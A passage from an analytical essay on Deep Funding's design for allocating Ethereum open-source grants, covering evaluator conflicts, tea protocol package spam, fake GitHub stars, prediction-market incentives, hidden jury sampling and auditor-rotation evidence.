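### Should every funded project supply an evaluator?

Verdict's designer concluded that the main obstacle was motivation, not the app. He proposes requiring each of the 98 repositories to supply at least one person to complete the evaluation before it can receive money. He thinks this is fair because the projects benefit from the system, and useful because their developers know the software best. The requirement would also produce almost five times as many jurors as GG24 attracted.

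His post does not discuss evaluators' conflicts of interest. An evaluator could rate their own project highly, mark down its competitors, or trade favours with another maintainer. If all 98 evaluators judged every project and each multiplied their own project's value by five, every estimate would rise by the same 1.7% and the shares would stay the same. Evaluators who exaggerated more than everyone else would gain, as would organisations that had several repositories and therefore several evaluators.

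Requiring maintainers to participate may also produce careless answers. A maintainer who only wants to unlock the money can accept the AI's dependency table unchanged, and the organisers would count the table as expert judgment.

The proposal would work better if maintainers could not judge their own projects' overall value or originality. On a $35,000 branch of the graph, raising a project's originality score from 80% to 90% would move $3,500 from its dependencies to the project. Verdict could remove these questions automatically, as Optimism did after someone disclosed a conflict. It could also check each evaluator's GitHub account against the contributors to other projects instead of relying on people to report their own ties. Excluding a maintainer from one of 98 projects would lose very little information.

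Excluding people with conflicts does more harm at the dependency level, where the conflicted person may be the only one who understands how the project uses the library. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, Müller (2026) describes from his own experience of research funding how strict conflict rules can push panels towards reviewers who know little about the field, who then rely more on polish and reputation. Deep Funding could ask the maintainer of another project that uses the same library, but most dependencies appear under only one repository. For those libraries, it may be better to keep the conflicted maintainer's judgment, publish the connection, and ask a second developer to check any large increase over the starting weight.

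## The tea protocol: inflating package counts and other visible activity

The tea protocol's founders wanted to calculate each open-source package's reward from public records of which software depends on which, rather than from votes, so people who wanted the money altered the records. Max Howell, who created Homebrew (a popular tool for installing software) and earned nothing from it, founded tea with Timothy Lewis. According to *What Happened to Tea.xyz* (2026), the project announced $8 million in funding in March 2022 and another $8.9 million that December.

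### How an empty package becomes important

Developers share reusable code as packages on public registries. The largest registry for JavaScript is npm, and anyone can publish there for free. Each package lists the other packages it needs, and tea built its dependency graph from these lists.

In tea's white paper, *A Decentralized Protocol for Open-Source Developers to Capture the Value They Create*, Howell, Borrel and colleagues propose rewarding packages through an algorithm called Proof of Contribution. The algorithm gives each package a score, teaRank, which Gitcoin's *Tea Protocol* compares to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. People can stake tokens (lock them up) on packages they trust, and the protocol divides its rewards among maintainers and stakers according to teaRank and stake. To claim rewards, a developer adds a file, tea.yaml, containing a cryptocurrency wallet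 address.

The tea team modified PageRank, but the original formula is enough to show the weakness. Every package starts with a score of 0.15 and passes on 85% of its total score, in equal parts, to the packages it depends on:

score of A = 0.15 + 0.85 × sum over A's dependents of (dependent's score / number of packages it depends on)

A package that nothing depends on scores 0.15. If someone publishes 99,000 empty packages that depend only on it, its score rises to about 12,600, or 84,000 times as much. Making two packages depend only on each other also raises each one's score from 0.15 to 1, nearly seven times as much, even if nobody uses either of them.

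Heise's *Open Source* describes a real case similar to the first example. More than 99,000 npm packages, most with random names, depended on one called random-job-selector, which depended on random-drink-selector and random-religion-selector.

### Hundreds of thousands of packages

People first abused tea by opening unwanted pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects). Web3 Is Going Just Great's *tea.xyz causes open source software spam problems again* reports that Howell seemed apologetic and promised to change the protocol to stop the abuse. People then turned to publishing empty packages of their own.

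By April 2024, Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 15,000 packages to reward themselves with Tea 'tokens'* had described a flood of packages that were neither harmful nor useful. Researchers at Phylum, a security company, found a script that published packages automatically, switching between many npm access keys and hiding behind a proxy. They concluded in *Digital Detritus*, now on Veracode's site, that this had been going on for months.

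The spam also reached RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. According to Socket's *tea.xyz Spam Plagues npm and RubyGems Package Registries*, RubyGems condemned the spam as exploitative and acted against accounts that existed only to spam. The cleanup temporarily delayed updates to the registry's index.

Phylum soon decided that its early estimates were too low. DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* gives its revised estimate that between 613,000 and 667,000 of the more than 890,000 new packages on npm in six months of 2024, or around 70%, were tea spam.

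Another wave came in late 2025. On 24 October, researchers at Amazon Inspector, a security-scanning service, began using a new detection rule and AI to look for tea.yaml files, copied or minimal code, predictable names and circular dependencies. By 12 November they had found over 150,000 packages, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*. They sent each one to the Open Source Security Foundation, which added it to a public list of malicious packages, usually within 30 minutes.

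AWS presents this as exponential growth from Sonatype's 15,000. But in 2024, Phylum had already counted four times as many packages as AWS, so the comparison makes the growth look much steeper than it was. The reports used different methods and covered different periods, so they probably can't be used to calculate a precise growth rate.

Researchers also disagreed about what to call the campaign. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* describes a self-replicating worm. One flagged package, recorded in OSV's *MAL-2025-180925* (2025), belonged to a group that typically carried scripts for publishing more packages under random names. Burckhardt, in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, rejects the worm label and treats the packages as more of the spam that his company, Socket, had watched for nearly two years. The campaign's purpose, to make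 worthless packages look widely used, matters more to a funder than the label.

All these waves came before tea's token started trading in June 2026, so the spammers didn't know what their reward would be worth. About a week after the launch, the token had fallen roughly 90% from its first-day high, according to *What Happened to Tea.xyz*. Nobody seems to have published how much the spammers earned. The fall in price doesn't show that spam caused the token to fail.

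tea kept teaRank. Its 2026 disclosure, Blockworks' *Tea Protocol*, also describes developer identity keys, checks on where code came from and validation of software builds. These could connect a package to a real author, but a real author can still publish a useless package.

### Six million suspected fake stars

Spammers can also inflate simpler measures than a place in a dependency graph, such as GitHub stars. Users star a repository to bookmark it or show approval, and sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) introduces StarScout, a program for finding suspicious stars in GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024.

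StarScout looks for accounts that star one repository and then do almost nothing else. It also looks for groups of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time. To count, a group needs at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, and each repository must receive at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days.

The program found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Fake accounts also star well-known projects as cover, so some of these stars had gone to repositories that had probably not bought any. The researchers therefore kept only the 18,617 repositories where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars and, in at least one month with more than 50 suspected fakes, more than half of that month's stars.

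The evidence that these stars were fake is good but indirect. StarScout flagged 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign that used suspicious stars. About 90% of all the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. Many of them seem to have been malware disguised as pirated software or game cheats, so their removal doesn't prove that their stars were fake.

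Fake stars did little to attract real ones. In the researchers' statistical model, a repository with 1% more fake stars in one month had 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. After that, the effect was slightly negative. Real stars had a first-month effect about five times as large. The researchers warn that this may not be causal, since an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and fail to attract users.

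These results should discourage anyone who buys stars to win users. They are less reassuring for a funder whose model uses star counts, because fake stars can influence the model without impressing anyone, as long as they stay in place until someone downloads the data.

### Which signals a project could fake

Deep Funding's entrants used many such counts, including stars, forks (copies of a repository), commits, contributors and downloads. In 2026, i-anasop found that signals based on stars and forks reduced agreement with the jury, while those based on shared contributors did not. Ash relied on the number of files that import a dependency. The table gives a rough assessment of how easily a dependency's developers could inflate each signal.

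| Signal | How to inflate it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stars and forks | Buy them | Easy |
| Commits | Run a script that makes trivial changes | Easy |
| Downloads | Run a script that downloads the package repeatedly | Easy, unless the registry discards repeats |
| Contributors | Submit small changes from extra accounts | Easy |
| Contributors shared with the parent project | Get a small fix accepted there, or put one of its developers' names on a commit | Moderate |
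| Files in the parent project that import the package | Get the parent project to change its code | Hard for outsiders, easy for its maintainers |

Shared contributors are easier to fake than they look. Git, the system that records changes to code, lets people put any name and email address on a commit. A library's owner could therefore credit a Hardhat developer with work the developer never did. A model could count only commits with a verified digital signature, but it would miss many legitimate contributions.

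Import counts are safer because they come from someone else's code. A model can still overrate a package based on them, since a package may be imported in many files and do little in any of them.

Some entrants reduced the effect of inflated counts while solving a different problem. In the 2025 thread *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, ewohirojuso described compressing extreme values so that a sudden surge in stars would not distort the model. The method measures how far a count is above the median, using the spread of the middle half of repositories as the unit, and compresses the result so that it never exceeds 2. Rising from four units above the median to eight adds only 0.07 to a repository's result, while rising from the median to one unit above it adds 0.92. Fake stars are therefore nearly useless to famous projects but can still help ordinary ones.

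### What a fake star would be worth

James describes his formula in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* in enough detail to calculate how much fake activity would raise a dependency's weight. For dependencies that are also among the 98 contest repositories, he adds 0.10 × log(1 + stars + forks + downloads) to the score, then converts the scores into weights. Doubling the sum of stars, forks and downloads therefore multiplies a dependency's weight by about 1.07 (2^0.10) before rescaling.

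Suppose a dependency receives 5% of $100,000. If it doubles its count and nothing else changes, its payment rises from $5,000 to about $5,340. A tenfold increase raises the payment to about $6,210.

The formula gives obscure projects the most reason to buy stars, because they need fewer to multiply their counts. A library with 1,000 stars and forks and no recorded downloads would need 1,000 more stars to double its count, so it would profit if they cost less than 34 cents each. A tenfold increase would take 9,000 stars and be profitable only if they cost less than about 13 cents each. A library that starts with 100 stars and forks would need only 100 more to double its count, and could pay up to $3.40 for each.

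James adds downloads to the same total as stars and forks, so for a library with a million monthly downloads, 1,000 fake stars would be worth about 50 cents altogether. Its developers would gain more by faking downloads, because a script could add a million a month at very little cost by requesting the package every 2.6 seconds. But James's download figures come only from the main registries for JavaScript, Python and Rust. For a library in Go, the language of go-ethereum and Prysm, the total would usually include only stars and forks, which makes stars worth buying.

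The sums in GG24 were much smaller than $100,000. In the organisers' example, go-ethereum passes $7,000 to its dependencies. A library with 5% of that would gain about $24 by doubling its count and $85 by increasing it tenfold. It could gain similar amounts from other projects that depend on it, but only if the organisers or the market's traders adopted a formula like James's. At this scale, buying stars would hardly be worth the trouble. But Yeung and colleagues designed Deep Funding for millions of dollars of recurring funding, and a project could buy stars once and benefit in every round.

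Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. Someone publishes a rule for scoring applicants, and the applicants change whatever the rule measures for as long as the gain is worth the effort. A designer who expects this will give less weight to a signal that is easy to fake, even if it has been informative so far, and more weight to one that applicants can improve only by doing useful work.

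Deep Funding's contests gave entrants no reason to avoid signals that projects could fake, such as GitHub stars. The contests scored models on existing data, collected when projects had little to gain from faking those signals. An entrant whose model relied on stars lost no points for making later payments easier to manipulate.

Faking popularity can also waste developers' money without changing the result. If the developers of all of a project's dependencies paid star sellers to double their popularity counts, and the formula treated the dependencies alike, every share would stay the same.

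### Checking that the code is really used

Deep Funding's graph already blocks the main trick used to game tea, which was publishing many packages that depend on one's own library. In tea, each new package started with a small score that it passed on to the library. In Deep Funding, all credit starts with Ethereum and passes down through the listed projects. Even 99,000 such packages would have no credit to pass on, because no listed project depends on them.

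The spam could still influence a model. The unsigned 2026 entry with boosted decision trees used a public database's count of the packages that depend on each library. Many empty packages could inflate that count even if they weren't in Deep Funding's graph.

A worthless package can receive money directly only if a listed project depends on it. The project's maintainers could arrange this by moving some of their code into a new package. If the new package received 10% of go-ethereum's $7,000, for example, the other dependencies would lose a total of $700.

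Verdict's designer built a filter that would catch some false dependencies. An AI agent searched each project's code for signs that the project did not use a listed package directly, often because another package had brought it in. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that the check took hours and cost $10 to $15, or about a tenth of a cent per project-dependency pair.

The filter's results are unclear. The post gives 13,099 pairs before filtering and 5,314 after, a drop of about 59%. But it also says that roughly 79% were unused or indirect, and removing those would have left only about 2,750. The post doesn't explain the difference.

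Whichever figure is right, the designer built the filter to remove clutter, and a determined maintainer could get past it by adding a line of code that really uses the new package. The next stage would be harder to game, because the agent reported how much of the project used each dependency and for what. A package used once for something trivial should receive a small weight. Maintainers could respond by using it in more places, but that would make their own software worse for a modest payment.

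### Bonds and a limit of 128

Yeung and colleagues propose a bond as a deterrent. Anyone who wants to add an edge to the graph would post one, and would lose it if the market or an evaluator did not place the new dependency in the project's top 128. Only those 128 would receive money.

A bond would make mass spam expensive. At $10 per edge, adding 99,000 packages would tie up $990,000, whereas publishing them on npm costs nothing. Whether the bond deters someone from adding a single false edge depends on the chance of losing it. If the edge would earn $35 and the bond is $100, cheating is profitable on average when that chance is below about 26%. Honest developers of small libraries would have to post the same bond, and they may be less willing than speculators to risk it.

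The limit of 128 causes a bigger problem for this plan. In the 2026 contest data, the median project had 46 dependencies and none had more than 70. A new dependency of any of those projects would rank in the top 128 however worthless it was, so its sponsor would never lose the bond. The organisers could fix this by requiring a minimum weight, or by letting an evaluator reject a dependency that the project doesn't need.

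For projects with longer lists, the limit would restrict how much spam could earn. The proposal assumes that the top dependency deserves about 128 times as much as the last, with shares inversely proportional to rank. The last would get about 0.14%, or $10 of go-ethereum's $7,000, but someone who filled the bottom 60 places would get about $810. In practice, they would probably get much less, because the jury's published weights fall faster. About a third of Hardhat's weights were below 0.01%, and 60 packages with 0.01% each would earn $42 in total.

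### Jurors who ignore popularity

If jurors don't reward popularity, people who build models to match the jurors' judgments have no reason to reward it either, and projects gain nothing from buying stars. This remedy would work even if nobody could detect fake stars. It would also be fairer than disqualifying projects with suspicious stars, since anyone could buy stars for a competitor. Even at 99% accuracy, StarScout would have wrongly flagged nearly 190 repositories.

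The 2026 results offer some support for this. Besides i-anasop's finding, duemelin reports that a model based on GitHub stars had an error of 0.4545, compared with about 0.35 for the unchanged seed weights. As duemelin points out, a program that helps run Ethereum may have far fewer stars than a popular library for building websites.

However, James's formula did reward popularity, and it led the public leaderboard for a time. The popularity term was small, and because it applied only to contest repositories, it may have helped by picking out important Ethereum projects such as ethers.js and gnark-crypto, which the jury favoured. All of these tests also relied on the same three repositories, whose maintainers had started from the AI's weights.

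Inflated usage figures could also influence jurors who have never looked at a project's GitHub page, because Verdict's AI summaries describe how widely each project is used.

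## Deep Funding's prediction market: hiding which projects will be judged

In a prediction market, people trade tokens whose final value depends on a future result, so the price is a running estimate of that result. Deep Funding's market runs on Seer, a prediction-market platform, and traders bet on the weight a jury would give each project. The organisers divide GG24's $350,000 among the projects according to the market's prices. The jury can examine only a few projects, and hiding which ones gives traders a reason to price them all carefully.

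### Betting on a jury

At the top level of the market, each of the 98 GG24 repositories has its own token. Anyone can exchange $1 for a full set of 98, and after the jury reports, each token pays its repository's jury weight in dollars. The weights sum to 1, so a full set always pays $1. Traders profit by holding more of the tokens priced below what they will pay. In the organisers' status update, go-ethereum was at 3.1%, or $0.031 a token. If the jury gave it 5%, a trader who had spent $31 on 1,000 of its tokens would get $50. Traders usually deal with an automated market maker, a program that holds a stock of tokens and raises a token's price as people buy it.

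Originality has separate markets. Each repository has an UP token that pays its originality score and a DOWN token that pays 1 minus that score. A third set of markets covers the dependencies.

Yeung and colleagues preferred this design to a contest partly because contests reward people for entering many models and winning with whichever does best. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which one person poses as several. If 30 entries are equally good and luck decides the winner, each has a 3.3% chance. An entrant who adds nine more raises their chance to 26% (10 out of 39) and risks nothing. Before GG24, Devansh Mehta went on the Greenpill Podcast to discuss a "White Hat Sybil attack" and what it had revealed, so the organisers had apparently already encountered the problem.

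Traders in the market have to stake money on every prediction. If someone buys UP tokens through one account and the same number of DOWN tokens through another, they have bought a full set, which pays back what it cost, less any fees.

However, Seer gives trading credits to builders who perform well. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains that builders keep any profit and, if they lose, return only what is left. A builder with credits in two accounts could bet in opposite directions. If one account gained $200 and the other lost $200, the builder would keep the gain and Seer would bear the loss. The credits bring back the incentive that the market was meant to remove, but only for people who can get credits in more than one account.

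The designers had other reasons for using a market. Traders can bet on the projects they know, whereas contest entrants had to supply every weight. *Gitcoin OSS Domain*, a planning report for GG24, says that weights from earlier rounds went out of date, and argues that continued betting would keep them current.

### Five winners out of ten

The trial market covered the same 45 repositories as the 2025 contest and ran alongside it. Traders staked over $10,000. The organisers subsidised ten model builders. Five made a profit and three made a minor loss, but the organisers don't say how the other two did.

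This is weak evidence of skill, although they called it good news. The market maker started with about $44,000 and ended with about $38,000. Leaving fees aside, traders as a group gained the roughly $6,000 it lost, so it would not be surprising if more of them won than lost.

The $6,000 loss is more informative than the number of winners, because with this kind of market maker, traders can profit as a group only if their trades leave prices closer overall to the jury's weights than the starting prices were. The organisers count the loss as the cost of information, assuming that the market improved on its starting prices, and the loss is evidence that it did.

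But traders may not have needed to understand the projects to make that improvement. The organisers settled the market with about 700 jury comparisons, and entrants could download 407 by the end of the contest. Anyone who fitted weights to the public file and traded before others did the same would probably have made money. Gasquez, who took part in the market, complains that when traders entered mattered more than how good their models were, which could drive good modellers away.

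The choice of formula also mattered. The organisers settled the market with the Huber loss, while the contest used squared errors. If that difference alone explains why the Ethereum Improvement Proposals got 30% in one fit and 17% in another, a trader who paid 20 cents for that token would have gained 50% under the formula that gave 30% and lost 15% under the other.

The GG24 figures are interim because the organisers planned to settle the market after GG25, the next Gitcoin round. The status update therefore contains no profits, losses or final weights. At the time of the update, model builders had placed $1,500 in trades, about $15 per repository, and the organisers had collected about 500 evaluations. Foundry, a toolkit for smart-contract developers, led with 3.3%, followed by go-ethereum.

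With so little trading, most of the $350,000 could follow the starting prices. The organisers acknowledge that the size of the market maker's stock affects the payments. Trades hardly move the prices if the stock is too large and swing them wildly if it is too small. The organisers suggest trying other market-maker formulas, because a project's funding shouldn't depend on how many tokens they supplied.

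### Can a market remove the jurors' bias?

Yeung and colleagues argue that market prices can be closer to the true value w than the jury's own estimate ŵ, partly because traders can't price in unpredictable noise. For example, if nobody can predict whether a tired juror will be generous to Prysm, traders can only price the jury's average answer. The designers therefore call the market a "denoisifier". The argument seems right if enough people trade.

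Their argument about bias is more doubtful. A token pays ŵ, which is w + b on average, where b is the jurors' bias. A trader who knows w and b will buy below w + b and sell above it, which pushes the price to w + b. The designers argue that traders who don't know the bias will trade on w alone and push the price to w. They suggest keeping traders from learning the bias by hiding the jurors' identities or choosing the jurors only after trading ends.

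That last step assumes that people who don't know the jurors expect their bias to be zero. A trader who can't name a single juror may still know that they will nearly all be Ethereum developers, and what Ethereum developers tend to overrate. It helps to split the bias into two parts:

b = β + δ

Here β is the average bias of the group the jurors are drawn from, and δ is how far the chosen jurors' bias differs from that average. Secrecy stops traders from predicting δ, but they can still learn β, so they will push the price towards w + β.

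Suppose a famous project deserves 2% of the money. Ethereum developers as a group overrate it by 1 percentage point, and the chosen jurors overrate it by another half point. Informed traders would price it at 3.5% if they knew who the jurors were and at 3% if they didn't. Out of $350,000, the project would get $12,250 with known jurors and $10,500 with secret ones, instead of the $7,000 it deserves, so secrecy would remove a third of the overpayment.

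A trader who understands w very well can't correct the rest. If this trader sells the token down to 2%, others will buy it at that price and collect 3% on average, so traders who price the token by what the project deserves lose money.

GG24's traders had plenty of information about β. The organisers had published the trial's comparisons, and *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes the jurors' habits. Contest entrants were also studying those habits. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Ash notes that jurors think in tiers and give several dependencies the same weight, whereas an ordinary model's weights would decline smoothly.

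The market's starting prices already had some of this bias because they came from the trial's winning model and, for the dependencies, from the seed weights. Maintainers leave most seed weights unedited, so traders, like contest entrants, often do best by staying close to them.

The secrecy was also incomplete. A committee decides which evaluations count in the settlement, and picks those with strong written reasons. The organisers publicly named its three members, Andrew Coathup, Conor Svenson and Mehta. Traders can therefore try to predict what these three find convincing, and projects know whom to lobby. The organisers say the committee "holds significant power" and describe it as a stopgap.

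### Preparing for an exam without knowing the questions

Hiding which repositories will be judged matters most for originality and dependencies, because the jury judges each of these for only some repositories. At the top level, the jurors' comparisons should produce a weight for every repository.

Yeung and colleagues handle this with conditional tokens. For originality, $1 buys a set with one token for each repository. If the jury evaluates ten repositories, each of their tokens pays 10 cents and the others pay nothing. Before the evaluation, traders can exchange a repository's token for its UP and DOWN tokens, and swap one of these for the other. If the jury never evaluates that repository, its UP and DOWN tokens also become worthless, and traders get their money back through the ten it does evaluate. The price of UP therefore depends on what the jury would say about the repository if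 it evaluated it, not on how likely that evaluation is.

Suppose a trader puts in $100, and the jury will evaluate ten of the 98 repositories. The trader believes that one repository has an originality score of 0.8, while its UP price implies 0.6, so the trader moves everything held in that repository into UP. If the jury evaluates it and agrees, that part of the investment returns $13.33 instead of $10. If the jury doesn't evaluate it, nothing changes. The average gain is only 34 cents, because the repository has about a 10% chance of selection. A trader who found an error of the same size in all 98 would get back $133.33 whichever ten the jury evaluated. (Large trades would also move the price, so real gains would be smaller.)

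The designers compare traders to students who must study every topic because any of them might be on the exam. The comparison is fair, but it conflicts with the designers' promise that traders can specialise. Someone who knows one repository very well has to tie up $100 for an expected profit of 34 cents.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear worked out when this kind of secrecy helps. In his main example, police can patrol only some roads. If they announce which ones, drivers obey the limit there and speed elsewhere. If they keep the locations secret, drivers weigh the benefit of speeding against the expected fine, and they obey everywhere if the fine is large enough but speed everywhere, including on patrolled roads, if it is too small.

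Secrecy is therefore the better policy when obeying is a small burden compared with the expected penalty. Lazear applies the same reasoning to schools. Students who learn easily will study everything for an unpredictable exam, but students who find learning hard may give up and would learn more if the teacher told them what to study.

By this reasoning, secrecy favours traders who use AI. Even if all of GG24's $1,500 in trades had gone into the market for the 3,677 dependency weights, that would be only about 41 cents per weight. No human expert would investigate a library for 41 cents, but an AI agent might, since Verdict's designer paid about a tenth of a cent for each simple check of a dependency. If the organisers want human experts to look closely at Prysm, they would probably do better to name it in advance and pay the experts.

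Conditional tokens also reduce a problem that Lazear's police face when there are few patrols. A token pays more when the jury evaluates fewer repositories, so studying each repository earns the same reward on average, though the reward is less certain.

### How much a small sample catches

Of the 83 repositories with dependencies to price, suppose traders neglect ten and leave bad starting weights in place. The organisers judge n repositories at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the neglected ten is:

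1 − C(73, n) / C(83, n)

C(73, n) is the number of ways to choose n repositories from the 73 that traders studied, and C(83, n) is the number of ways to choose n from all 83.

After a neglected repository is picked, the jury must still be accurate enough to show that the repository's price is wrong. The last column of the table assumes that the jury does this half the time.

| Repositories judged | Chance of picking a neglected one | Chance of picking one and showing the error |
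|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 17% |
| 10 | 74% | 47% |
| 20 | 95% | 73% |

The Level III leaderboard depended on a sample of three, which would usually miss all ten badly weighted projects. Even when the jury finds one, the other nine keep their bad weights unless the organisers respond by judging more projects.

Half the time may be optimistic for small errors, because duemelin's fit to the trial data missed a typical comparison by a factor of nearly 8. If comparisons err independently, averaging ten for the same project reduces the typical error to a factor of about 1.9. The jury's estimate would then have to differ from the price by a factor of about 3.7 (two standard errors) before the organisers could be fairly sure the price was wrong. With 40 comparisons, a factor of 1.9 would be enough. At the top level, GG24 had about 200 comparisons for 98 repositories. Each comparison involves two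 repositories, so each repository had around four, and the estimate would have to differ from the price by a factor of nearly 8. Verdict's jurors may be more consistent than the trial's, but that would be partly because they have all seen the same AI recommendations.

The originality judgments are closer to the designers' plan. Verdict assigns each juror three randomly chosen repositories to rate. About 50 ratings would cover roughly 39 of the 98 repositories, so each repository has a 40% chance of being rated. Most of the rated repositories would have only one rating, however, and a single juror's opinion is a poor check on a market price.

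A hidden sample helps mainly by giving traders a reason to study projects before the jury reports, although it finds few errors directly.

### Judging the suspicious cases

An early Deep Funding project page describes a jury that judges a "randomly selected set of contributions". Yeung and colleagues now propose that the jury examine a project when its price is volatile, when someone seems to be manipulating the price, or when someone pays for an evaluation. The jury's answer could then replace the market price. Gitcoin's *About This Round* similarly lets an evaluator or the round operator overrule a suspicious price in GG24.

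The designers see paid evaluations as a deterrent. Manipulators have less reason to try if they know that anyone can pay for a jury evaluation, so people should rarely need to buy one.

The organisers' example shows why they need something like this. A project buys its own UP token until the price implies 100% originality, and evaluators later judge it at 80%. The organisers say the project loses money to the traders who bet against it. But on a $35,000 branch, 100% originality is worth $7,000 more to the project than 80%. If it bought 5,000 tokens at an average of 90 cents and they paid 80 cents each, it would lose $500 on the tokens and still finish $6,500 ahead.

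Other traders can counter this by selling UP until the price returns to 80%, which is why the organisers describe manipulation as a profit opportunity for those traders. But the traders need enough money and time to do this. Gasquez warns that a project might find it worthwhile to game the market at the last minute, when nobody has time to respond. The organisers could make this harder by paying projects according to the average price over the final weeks.

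Random selection alone would hardly deter the project in the example. Suppose it loses $500 and the extra funding if the jury evaluates it, and otherwise keeps the $7,000. With a 10% chance of evaluation, it makes over $6,200 on average. Manipulation becomes unprofitable only when the chance exceeds 93%. The chance could be that high if the jury reliably examined suspicious cases, which is a strong argument for having it do so.

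The drawback is that the designers' calculation for conditional tokens depends on random selection. They note that a project's originality must be uncorrelated with its chance of evaluation. Targeting creates a correlation because projects that attract suspicion are more likely to have something wrong with them.

For example, suppose a project has a 10% chance of turning out to be largely copied. The jury would rate its originality at 0.5 if it is copied and 0.8 if it is not. Copying would probably arouse suspicion, so the chance of evaluation is 50% if the project is copied and 5% if it is not. Copying would then be present in more than half of the cases where the jury evaluates the project. A trader's UP tokens matter only if an evaluation takes place, so the right price for them is 0.64. But if the jury never examines the project, its expected originality is 0.78. On a $35,000 branch,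 the project would then receive about $4,900 too little, because the correct token price reflects the higher chance of copying when an evaluation takes place.

Targeting also lets traders ignore projects that get little attention. Nobody argues about a neglected library, so its price doesn't move and never triggers an evaluation. If the jury evaluated only projects with volatile or suspicious prices, the ten neglected repositories in the earlier calculation would have almost no chance of being selected.

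A trader with a large position can also influence the selection by buying and selling repeatedly until the price looks volatile. In the $100 example, knowing that the jury would evaluate the repository would raise the expected gain from 34 cents to $3.33. A famous project can pay for an evaluation because it expects the jurors to like it. If its price is 4% and it expects them to say 6%, it stands to gain $7,000, far more than a fee of a few hundred dollars. Obscure projects that jurors underrate will not pay for evaluations, so paid evaluations would tend to add the jurors' bias to the payments, even where market prices did not reflect it.

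The organisers could keep random and targeted judgments separate. A hidden random draw would settle the trades, so prices would still mean the same thing. A targeted evaluation would correct the project's funding without changing what its tokens pay out. Manipulators would then lose their extra funding but not necessarily their bets, so the organisers might also need a penalty.

Verdict already departs from random selection at the top level, because jurors choose three favourites themselves. Traders can guess that leading projects will get more comparisons, so they have less reason to study lower-ranked ones.

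### What people do when they know the schedule

People who know exactly when they will be measured can change their behavior for those times, as a study of air pollution in the United States suggests. Many official monitors record particle pollution only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days using satellite data from 2001 to 2013, which also covered the days when the ground monitors were off. Pollution near the monitors was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the pattern is hard to explain without the schedule. Zou also found that local governments issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that they helped time the reductions.

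The effect is small, perhaps because most drivers and factories can't easily rearrange their activities around one day in six. People who submit weights to Deep Funding can easily change them, as entrants showed at Level III by getting perfect scores once they had the answers.

Hiding what will be tested helps, but people can learn from past tests. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of an AI developer and an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. The developer has no reason to improve at anything outside a fixed, published list of tasks, but if the evaluator draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might be on it. Secrecy can even lead the developer to work on tasks the evaluator doesn't know about, if the developer thinks they might come up.

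With repeated tests, the developer gradually learns which kinds of task the evaluator uses. Truong and colleagues start with a developer whose beliefs match what society needs, and prove a limit on how much society can lose as those beliefs shift:

loss ≤ 4B × m / (m + N)

N is the number of possible tasks, m is the number the evaluator has revealed so far, and B is the largest possible difference in performance on one task. With 83 repositories, the limit reaches B, the worst possible loss, in the tenth round if there are three draws a round, and in the third if there are ten. After that, the formula guarantees nothing, though the actual loss may still be small.

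The simulation used test results from 48 AI systems, and the evaluator knew of tasks for only four of eight skills. The loss grew over 200 rounds, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks each time, but it stayed below about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, much less than the formula allows. When the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps in its list, the loss rose at first and then fell.

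If Deep Funding's organisers draw every repository with equal probability, past draws won't help anyone predict the next one, but if they favour leading or volatile projects, traders will soon learn the pattern. The jury's published answers also reveal β, however fairly the projects are drawn. A smaller sample reveals less, but it adds noise to results that are already very noisy.

### What secrecy cannot correct

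If every juror overrates famous projects, a larger random sample will contain the same error. Judging all 83 repositories instead of three would catch every neglected one, but it would leave β unchanged and make the organisers more certain of the wrong weights.

Some people also know the selection before trading ends. A maintainer who fills in a dependency table knows which project the jury has judged and what the answer was, and could buy the right tokens. Mehta also knows, because he sat with many maintainers as they worked. There is no sign that he or the maintainers traded on this, but Gitcoin's round rules do not forbid jurors to trade. The organisers could ban it, though a ban would be hard to enforce against anonymous accounts.

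The organisers also released the Level III answers while the market was still unsettled. If they settle it with the same weights, traders can make safe profits on those three projects and have less reason to study the others. To avoid this, they would need to settle the market on projects that nobody had seen in the contest.

A random draw also can't find a dependency that is missing from the graph. Yeung and colleagues report that maintainers complained about absent dependencies as well as irrelevant ones. If the organisers left out a library, it has no token, so traders can't bet on it and the jury can't select it.

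To measure a bias that all the jurors share, the organisers would need a separate check on the jurors, such as the independent repeat measurements that researchers used to test pollution auditors in Gujarat.

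## Pollution audits in Gujarat: random assignment and rotation of judges

In an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, engineers repeated auditors' pollution measurements at factories, usually within a couple of weeks. The experiment also changed who chose and paid the auditors, so it is relevant to choosing jurors as well as checking them. Deep Funding's organisers have not published a trial of juror rotation, so the best evidence comes from settings like this one, where someone reassigned the judges and measured the results.

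### When the factory hires its auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who took samples three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that seem strict as written. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify anyone who filed a false report. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

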